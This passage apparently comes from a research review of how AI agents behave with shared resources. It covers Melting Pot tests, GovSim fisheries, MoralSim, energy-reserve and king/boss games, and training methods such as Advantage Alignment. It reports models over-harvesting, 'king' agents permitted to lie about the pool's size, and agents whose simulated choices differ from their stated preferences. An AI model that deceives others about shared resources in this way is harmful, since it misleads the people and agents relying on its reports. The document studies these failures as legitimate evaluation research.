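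If a random agent chopped 20 trees and a greedy one chopped 100, an agent that chopped 60 would have an affinity of 0.5. Around the first peak in reward, the agent still went after trees when only one to three remained, and deforestation followed. By the end of training, its affinity was close to zero with six or fewer trees and rose sharply at seven. The grid usually held six to nine trees at that stage.

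This probe can detect the wrong goal before the forest disappears, because it tests the agent under scarcity it has rarely met. But it does not show that the final agent values trees, because the agent was alone and sparing them increased its own later reward. The published graph shows one randomly chosen run, and other runs had the same pattern. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

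The agent that followed a bad guide failed for a different reason. During training, its partner always knew the right order in which to visit the coloured spheres and sometimes left partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. Because following had never been a mistake in training, the agent also followed a partner that took the wrong order, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

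When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of ability. With the bad guide, by contrast, it still moved skilfully through a world full of obstacles, but towards the wrong places. An evaluator who recorded only the score could not have told these two failures apart.

An agent trained among restrained harvesters could learn to match what others take instead of learning restraint. To detect this, a tester could pair it first with a restrained partner and then with a greedy one. If it takes more with the greedy partner, it has probably learned to imitate.

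More varied training can help. In the coin-collecting game, agents trained with coins at different places in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere. But the researchers warn that designers cannot easily anticipate everything that should vary.

### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Melting Pot turns the change of partners into a fixed procedure:

1. The designers publish a training world, called a substrate, with its map and rules.
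2. A research team trains its agents there by any method it likes. These are the agents under test, or focal population.
3. The designers separately train background partners, which the tested agents never meet during training.
4. They combine the world with these partners to make a held-out scenario, used only for testing.
5. The tested agents play without learning any further, and their average return is the main score.

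The designers make the background partners by rewarding particular behaviours and then link those behaviours with simple code. For example, one partner in Clean Up cleans only if others are cleaning. The designers check each candidate over 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that do not behave as intended.

Scenarios come in several forms. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to established customs. A third form, universalisation, fills every position with copies of one tested agent. A group of two cleaners and five eaters might do very well in Clean Up, but seven copies of an eater would soon run out of apples.

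In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on 21 worlds and about 85 scenarios, training each agent for a billion steps. They also trained prosocial versions, whose reward was the average of everyone's rewards. Many agents did well with their training partners but badly with agents they hadn't trained with. In Stag Hunt, prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones on average, but in Clean Up they were the only ones that did significantly better than random agents.

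Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios, with three training runs per algorithm. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall but did best in several social dilemmas, including Clean Up and the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest. Concern for the group therefore seems to help most in worlds with shared resources, though it leaves agents open to exploitation elsewhere.

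The main score covers only the tested agents, so it can reward exploitation. If background partners clean the river, an agent that only eats will score well. Both teams suggest checking whether the tested agents make the background partners worse off. In the 2021 results, background partners generally earned more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones, though not in the cooking worlds, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task.

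To compare scores across scenarios, the designers rescale them:

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

The worst and best returns usually come from a random agent and from an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. Rescaled scores can mislead when the random agent scores very poorly. If it scores −100 and the best agent tested scores 5, an agent that scores 0 has a rescaled score of 0.95, even if real cooperation would earn 50. Agapiou and colleagues found this problem in the Coins game, where rescaled scores were high although none of the agents had learned to cooperate. In one group of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent partners.

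### When contests reward something else

A public contest used Melting Pot to find cooperative agents. The contest attracted 23 teams and tested most entries for 80 episodes in each of 51 held-out scenarios. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular worlds. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether high scores reflected cooperation.

The organisers labelled each scenario with the social abilities it demanded, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels. For each entry, they estimated a probability θ of meeting each demand when it was present, and a base rate ρ for when it was absent. They multiplied the relevant values to predict the entry's score, so strength in one ability could not make up for weakness in another.

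High-scoring entries had higher base rates, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that did not require these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and following conventions. The high-scoring entries may therefore have gained much of their advantage where cooperation did not matter. The evidence is limited because few scenarios required some of the abilities, and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly.

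The Concordia contest applied the same approach to language-model agents. Concordia is a simulation in which agents describe their intended actions in words, and a "game master" decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part in late 2024 and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed on the code and prompts around it.

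Across five worlds, agents played social-dilemma games on a reality show, chose a pub with friends, haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with changed settings and unfamiliar partners, in both resident and visitor modes.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent". Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests overfitting.

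The five leading agents and the baseline then played one another. The table shows their Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength also used in chess.

| Agent | Elo, held-out scenarios | Elo, final round |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

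The leader on the held-out scenarios came last in the final round, below the baseline, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. The eventual winner had been fourth before the final. The top five were then only 26 Elo points apart, and under the usual formula a 26-point lead gives an expected score of just 54 per cent in a direct match. Still, the reversal shows that success with one set of unfamiliar agents may not predict success with another.

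The contest provides better evidence about skill than about values. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent would do well only if it found opportunities for mutual gain, so a capable selfish agent should cooperate too. None of the five worlds had a renewable stock that agents could exhaust. The performance of a small model from 2024 is also weak evidence of what current models can do.

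### Repeated runs and rare failures

To judge a training method, researchers have to repeat the training. Testing one trained agent in a thousand games lets them measure that agent precisely, but not predict what the same training would produce next time. Players in the same game are also not independent observations, because each responds to the others, so Huynh and colleagues used the game rather than the player as the unit of analysis.

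Averages can also describe behaviour that never occurs. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often language models cooperated when they remembered histories of different lengths. In one dilemma, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 66.6 per cent of the time with a history length of 80, with a standard deviation of 46.9. Two runs of full cooperation and one of none would give almost the same figures. The same model cooperated 99.3 per cent of the time at length 3, so a test at that length alone would have made it look dependable, but it cooperated 0.7 per cent of the time at length 2 and never at length 5.

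A small number of runs cannot rule out rare failures, such as the 5 per cent of DQN trials that Pihlakas saw go badly wrong. If all of five runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If all of a hundred runs succeed, that limit falls to about 3 per cent.

Some common ways of cleaning data would remove the runs that matter here. In another of their grid worlds, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each condition and discarded the best and worst before averaging. That is reasonable for showing typical behaviour, but it would hide a collapse that happened in one run out of ten.

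The table lists common failures and a test that helps to identify each one.

| Failure | Visible sign | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tied to one map or stock level | Restraint disappears when the map or stock changes | New layout, and a start with few trees |
| Restraint only while it pays | Healthy trees among partners that retaliate | Partners that always hold back, with time to adapt |
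| Dependence on punishment | Healthy trees but a low or falling peace score | Disable the beam after training |
| Imitation of partners | Harvest follows the partners' harvest | One restrained partner, then one greedy partner |
| Cooperation by default | Same contribution whatever the stakes | A payoff under which contributing helps nobody |
| One exploited agent | High total, with one very low return | Returns and work for each agent |
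| Free riding on strangers | High score for the tested agents alone | Background partners' returns with and without them |
| Lack of skill | Poor results even when cooperation would pay | The same agent alone, or training with a shared reward |
| Rare collapse | Large spread between runs | Many training runs, with the worst reported |

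## Language-model agents in shared-resource worlds

Unlike an agent trained from scratch in an orchard, a large language model already has habits from earlier training, first on a huge body of text and then on examples of helpful and acceptable answers. In most of the studies below, researchers don't train the model any further, so they are testing for values it already had. They describe the world in words, ask the model to choose an action, and carry out its answer.

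The experimenter did not choose everything that shaped the language model and cannot inspect all of it. The description of the world also affects the agent, so calling the resource fish rather than rubbish can change what the agent does even when the payoffs stay the same. Agents can also talk to each other, as they do in GovSim and the Concordia contest, so a group may take less of the resource because it reached an agreement.

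### The first GovSim results

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five each with the fishery, the pasture and the river. The table shows their main comparison. A group that harvested perfectly would have earned 120 units per agent.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
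| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Most of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month. GovSim agents harvest before their first conversation, so these groups never got the chance to agree on a limit.

The researchers also tested whether a working agreement would hold after a greedy agent joined. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable harvest. Then a fifth joined, which was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing about the earlier months. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the equality score fell from 94 to 72 out of 100. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large harvest at first and cut back after the others talked to it.

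### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

Moral philosophers use the term universalisation for asking "What if everyone did that?" Piatti and colleagues expected this question to help agents preserve a shared resource because it draws attention to what happens when a whole group acts greedily. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. On average, groups then survived four months longer and each agent harvested 29 more units.

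The added sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they otherwise had to work out. The improvement could therefore have come from the moral question, the limit, or both.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that the number mattered. It repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per condition. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted the year, as did DeepSeek-V3, a newer model. The weaker models again failed without the added sentence, but several succeeded with it.

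| Model | Months without the sentence | Months with it | Catch per agent with it (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 115.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 20.0 |

GPT-4o's results are the most informative. Without the sentence, its agents already kept the fish stock from collapsing, but they fished too little, catching only 71.3 tons each. With the sentence, their catch rose by more than 60 per cent. Learning the safe limit could lead an agent to take more fish, but an appeal to restraint should not. GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake at once to catching exactly the maximum sustainable amount, which also looks like following a number. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving one group only the limit and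 another only the moral question.

### Rubbish instead of fish

Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which rubbish piles up. Each agent decides how much of its own time to spend clearing it, and the house becomes unlivable if too much accumulates. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Eight of eleven models kept the house livable for the full year in every run, whereas only three of them had sustained the fishery that consistently.

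The researchers suggest that the models try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also saw agents discuss a cleaning rota, which never happened in the fishery, and suspect that the models learned this custom from text about household chores. A simpler explanation may be that some agents tend to name large amounts, which would empty a lake but keep a house very clean. Whichever explanation is right, a model that passes one version and fails the other has not shown a general concern for shared resources.

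### Mixing careful and careless models

In another experiment, Curvo and colleagues put different models in the same fishery. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted the year in every run. GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons in the first month, a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10, and GPT-4o-mini agreed. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted the year. With three, the lake was empty after a month.

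Groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents had perfect scores, but four GPT-4-turbo agents with a single GPT-4o-mini partner lasted only 3.7 months on average. A likely reason is that a fixed quota becomes unsafe once the stock has dropped. After a first catch of 60 tons, the lake recovers only to 80, and five agents that each take 10 tons a month from then on will empty it in month 4. The DeepSeek agents did cut their catches when the lake was low. This difference can't be seen in runs where the lake never runs low, even if the agents score perfectly.

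### Scores for newer models

Later studies changed the rules, so scores for the models of 2026 can't be compared directly with those from 2024. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* offers the closest comparison. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in the GovSim fishery. Each agent needed 7 tons a month and starved once it had used up its savings, so the five agents together needed 35 tons from a lake that could supply 50. Even so, only 72.5 per cent of the 40 runs lasted 12 months, and only 52.5 per cent had no starvation.

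*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports much higher scores. Four agents shared a pool of 120 dollars. In each of 12 rounds, every agent could take up to 30 dollars, and whatever remained then doubled, up to the original 120. GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model o3 each sustained the pool in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two.

GPT-4o-mini had emptied the GovSim lake in a month, so its perfect score here probably reflects an easier game. The payoff for an agent that takes z dollars is

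π = z/3 + (dollars left in the pool)/4

An agent that takes 3 more dollars gains 1 point but loses 0.75 because less remains in the pool, so its net gain is only 0.25 points. In GovSim, by contrast, an agent keeps every ton it catches and earns nothing from fish left in the lake.

Borah's agents also knew how many rounds remained. A group that took 60 dollars in every round would earn 80 points a round, or 960 in total. Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned exactly 920, the total for taking 60 dollars in each of the first eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the last. GPT-5's groups averaged 925. These totals suggest that the agents protected the pool only while they would need it again. Emptying it at the end helped each agent slightly but lowered the group's total by 40 points.

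More recent models have also failed in harder worlds, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did in the OpenHarvest orchard.

### One agent with power over the pool

Borah then gave one of the four agents more power, following an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues had run with people. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the three workers took, but has the same 30-dollar limit. A "king" also chooses last and may take whatever is left. In the final version, the king announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it. All four agents run on the same model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

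| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five more models had the same general pattern, although Gemini 3.1 Flash matched GPT-4o's perfect score with an honest king.

Even a selfish king can earn more by not taking everything. Suppose the other three players take 15 dollars each and leave 75. A king who takes all 75 earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes 15 earns 20 points and leaves 60 dollars, which doubles to restore the original 120. Over twelve such rounds, he earns 240 points. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 per cent of what remained and ended every game in the first round.

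The models could apparently recognise a better strategy than the one they used in the simulation. In separate questions, Borah asked them to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. All six chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. It is therefore risky to predict an agent's behaviour from its answers to such questions.

Even the kings that preserved the pool may not have valued it. In the successful runs that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one.

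### An energy reserve under scarcity

Agents may also look restrained because they have no need to take more. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested this by making a shared resource gradually scarcer. Four copies of a model each manage a household with its own battery, and they share an energy reserve that holds up to 60 kWh. The reserve refills each day by

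r · S · (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r sets the speed. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. After using their own power, the households need 11 kWh a night between them. The researchers kept this demand fixed and lowered r, so that the fastest possible refill fell from 13.75 kWh to 11, then 10, then 9.17.

Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. It also included a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve held later, but no instruction to protect the reserve. The agents could not talk to each other. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full on average, on a scale from 0 (never below half) to 1 (always empty). Each figure is an average of ten runs of 24 rounds.

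| Model | Demand 80% of fastest refill | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy until doing so required a small sacrifice. At the highest level of scarcity, each household had to give up just under half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 it used each night, or add that much of its daytime surplus to the reserve. But the reserve ran practically dry in 29 of 30 runs, and nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half. Testing only the first two conditions would have made all three models look responsible.

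Selfishness alone does not explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested households would do if they followed fixed rules and planned ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, these households preserved the reserve in all four conditions. With 0.90, they drained it about as badly as the models did. The models acted like selfish agents that gave too little weight to later rounds. The researchers add that poor planning, an incomplete understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

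### Hundreds of agents and imitation

The two-action common-pool game, in which models write their strategies as code, shows what may happen when many people use such agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for two sets of 512 strategies each. One set followed instructions such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other "selfish" or "opportunistic".

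Interpretations of "prosocial" differed between models. When every agent used a collective strategy, Claude and GPT groups did well at all sizes up to 256 agents, but a group of 64 Gemini agents reached only half the possible welfare. Gemini groups of four had done well with any mixture of strategies.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who could change their model and their instruction. After each set of games, a user compared results with a random other user and copied that user's choice with probability

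1 / (1 + exp(−(other's payoff − own payoff)))

with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and one whose payoff was 0.1 higher 52.5 per cent of the time. This slight preference had a large effect over 2,000 generations.

| Group size | Users choosing collective instructions | Share of possible welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

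Small groups gave collective users a chance to benefit from one another. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, and its members earn a lot. A group of 64 almost certainly includes both kinds of user, so the selfish ones have someone to exploit.

The results depended on how strongly users favoured higher payoffs, but the risk was always greater in larger groups. Each agent's strategy stayed fixed, so the agents did not change their values, but users replaced the agents. Even a model that reliably follows prosocial instructions cannot prevent this if people stop giving it those instructions.

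### Agents that write their own rules

Real communities often respond to such pressures by making rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the agents of the GovSim fishery can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law might cap catches, fine an agent, share out savings or expel an agent. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the world, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority stays in force.

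The study used three versions of the lake. The first, described above, could supply more than the agents needed. In the second, the lake shrank until it provided just enough over the whole year. In the third, it shrank until it could supply only 28 tons, enough for four agents but not five. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 months and nobody starved. Expelled agents did not count as starved.

| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
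|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws raised success by 22.5 percentage points under abundance and gave no real advantage under fatal scarcity. The gain under abundance is uncertain because its p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for the study's six comparisons.

In the smallest lake, the agents could have saved the group by expelling one member early. They proposed expulsions often but voted nearly all of them down. Of the 118 proposals whose preview named the agents to be expelled, 91 would have removed at least two, which was more than necessary, and only one of those 91 passed. When the group began with 100 tons in a common treasury, the success rate rose to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

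The researcher then changed only how the ballot presented one expulsion law. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent to be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Voters had not overlooked the expulsion, since two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned it in their stated reasons.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Under fatal scarcity, 91 per cent of agents accepted their own expulsion when the instructions included a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent when the sentence was about self-interest. An experimenter who used only the first sentence might have concluded that these models value the group above themselves.

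### Moral framing in MoralSim

A change of wording can also change what is at stake. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) introduces MoralSim, which sets the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in moral stories. In one story, two companies train competing language models and decide each month whether to violate their users' privacy. In a month with 100 new users, each company gains 50 of them if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gains 75 and the other 25. If both do, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. The other stories involve truthful reporting under a contract and a choice between a harmful and a safe cleaning product.

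The researchers paired each of the two games with each of the three stories and a neutral version. The model's partner either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the conditions a low payoff could end the game early. This gave 32 conditions, each with five runs. The prompts set no explicit goal. The table shows how often each model cooperated or, in the public goods game, how much of its money it contributed.

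| Model | Reasoning model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0% | 7.9% |

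Every model cooperated more in the moral stories, but none did so consistently. In these stories, violating privacy harms users outside the game and misreporting breaks a promise, so an agent with ordinary moral values has reasons to cooperate that the neutral version lacks. The increase therefore may not be just a reaction to loaded words. The results are harder to reconcile with a general concern for the partner's payoff, which should have produced more cooperation in the neutral version too.

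### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In MoralSim's moral stories, the three reasoning models in the table cooperated in 23 per cent of cases on average, compared with 50 per cent for the other six models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion in a public goods game where agents could pay to punish free riders. According to Borah's summary, reasoning models opted out of punishing more often and free-rode more, which reduced their own earnings as well as the group's.

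Comparisons between different models are weak evidence about how reasoning affects cooperation, because the models differ in many other ways. In MoralSim, the reasoning model o3-mini cooperated more than two of the models that did not reason. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are more closely matched, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1, which reasons, cooperated less than V3, but only by 7 percentage points in the moral stories.

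A better test varies the amount of reasoning within one model, as two of the 2026 studies did. In the lake too small for five agents, extended reasoning raised success from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. However, all eleven successful groups survived by reducing their membership, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the agents became kinder to one another. In the energy reserve at the highest scarcity, more reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no significant difference to GPT or Grok.

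The games also reward different behaviour. MoralSim's partners never change their behaviour, so defecting always earns a higher payoff, and a model that calculates well will defect unless it values something besides that payoff. When the resource is renewable, an agent that looks far enough ahead has a selfish reason to take less. Reasoning could therefore make a model greedier in the first kind of game and more restrained in the second without changing its values. That would explain part of the disagreement, but not why GPT and Grok kept draining the reserve. The evidence so far does not support a general claim that reasoning makes models more selfish.

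### Training models to cooperate or compete

Researchers can also train a model further in a social dilemma, instead of testing the values it already has. Tennant and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they gave a language model moral rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, its new behaviour carried over to similar games. This is a useful test of transfer, but a game with the same two kinds of choice is still very different from a fishery.

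Training a model on its own payoff has the opposite effect, making it less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games. They labelled the choices in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma "A" and "B" because the game was probably in the models' training data. The models cooperated some of the time at first but drifted towards constant defection, and all of them also ended up greedy in the other two games.

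In Trust-and-Split, one of those games, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so neither knows what the coins are worth to it until they compare hands. The players exchange messages, and then each says how many of the ten coins it wants. If both ask for all ten, they get five each. The best policy for the pair is to be honest and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, which earns each player about 50 points a round on average. Two greedy players average 27.5 points each. The trained agents told the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

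The researchers countered this with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how the partner is doing. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent could have expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ

where Bₜ is the partner's advantage, the sum covers earlier rounds k, and β sets how much the extra term matters. Take β and γ as 1, and suppose that giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 1, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and training reinforces the gift. If they add up to −1, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well for it and to withhold when they have not.

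The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Trained on | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' rewards added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the combined reward did best with each other but were easy to exploit. Those trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated fairly well and lost little to greedy opponents, but they took advantage of partners that always cooperated, scoring 44.9 to the partner's 37.1. They seem to have learned reciprocity as a strategy rather than concern for the partner. The method is also unreliable, since two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, failed.

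Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters in Overcooked and in Melting Pot's Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter model that had to choose individual movements in Clean Up fired the cleaning beam in 96 per cent of its decisions and collected no apples. It kept firing without first turning to face the dirt, and sometimes when no dirt was in view. Someone who counted only cleaning attempts might have mistaken this for very public-spirited behaviour.

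The researchers then replaced single movements with a menu of feasible tasks, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", and left navigation to ordinary code. They also gave each agent its own small set of trainable weights so that different agents could learn different roles. Every agent received the team's total reward.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Clean Up (apples) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
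|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single movements | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, with menu | 0 | 76.6 |
| Trained, with menu, one set of weights for all | 0.1 | 90.4 |
| Trained, with menu, separate weights | 93.3 | 95.7 |

In Commons Harvest, the menu alone produced most of the gain, so the untrained model had scored zero because it lacked skill. In Clean Up, the agents needed both the menu and separate weights, because some had to clean while others ate. Every agent received the team's total reward, so those that cleaned earned as much as those that ate. These results therefore show that small models can learn to divide the work, but not that they would do so if it lowered their own reward.

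Mao and Perrault also found that reward was a poor guide to cooperation. In an Overcooked kitchen where each cook could make soup alone, the team scored well even though one cook did all the work. In Commons Harvest, the agents became much better at keeping the apple patches alive, but their reward hardly rose.

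## Whether results carry over to people and realistic AI systems

Whether results from a small simulated world carry over depends on what researchers want to predict. A simulation might correctly predict how many fish a group of people will leave in a lake and still be wrong about who will limit their catch, or why.

### An AI planner tested on people

The clearest success with people involves an AI that manages a shared resource for others. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on simulated players and then had it manage the resource for real ones. Its objective was to maximise the players' total earnings, rather than to win votes as in the earlier Democratic AI.

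Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 flowers. In each round the planner hands out flowers from the pool. Each player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest, and the returned amount grows by 40 per cent. Suppose everyone receives 50 flowers. If all four return 36 and keep 14, the pool refills. If one player keeps all 50 and the others still return 36, the pool falls to about 151.

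The researchers compared the planner with simple rules of the form

eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/Σcⱼ

Here eᵢ is what player *i* receives, R is the size of the pool, and cᵢ is what that player returned in the previous round. With w = 1, everyone gets an equal share, so free riders can live on what others return. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what players returned, so a player who returns nothing in one round has nothing to return in the next and receives nothing from then on.

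The researchers used several hundred games between people to train neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained the planner on these imitations and tested each rule on 40 new groups for 40 rounds.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (w = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares (w = 0) | 60% | 0% |
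| AI planner | 65% | about 36% |

Groups under the planner earned about 150 per cent more than those under proportional shares, the best of the simple rules. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4, although the planner received no reward for equality. It gave fairly equal shares when the pool was full and favoured players who returned a lot when it was low. When players returned nothing, it usually cut them off for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back.

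Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that does much the same, by setting w to (R/200)²². With a full pool, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 flowers about a third of the allocation is split equally, at 180 about a tenth, and at 100 practically none. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the planner, and their earnings were more equal. A retrained planner later earned players slightly more than the rule, but they still preferred the rule and judged it fairer. Some of that preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the rule worked but gave only the planner's objective.

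The simulated players correctly predicted how people would respond to the new rule, which was not in their training data. This is strong evidence that the simulation's results carry over to people in this game. But these players had learned from people playing the same game, whereas the agents in most of the experiments above learned from reward alone. All the participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the planner capped what each of them could take, whereas an open fishery has no such cap.

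### People and agents in Clean Up

Researchers had used Clean Up in many studies of cooperation, but until recently nobody had checked whether people behave like trained agents in the game. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, 120 people played it in groups of five, as did 120 agents in each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike and people saw only their own cleaning record.

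Both people and agents cleaned more, and collected more apples, when they were identifiable. For the agents this is hardly surprising, because their reward contained a concern for reputation:

r = apples − α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

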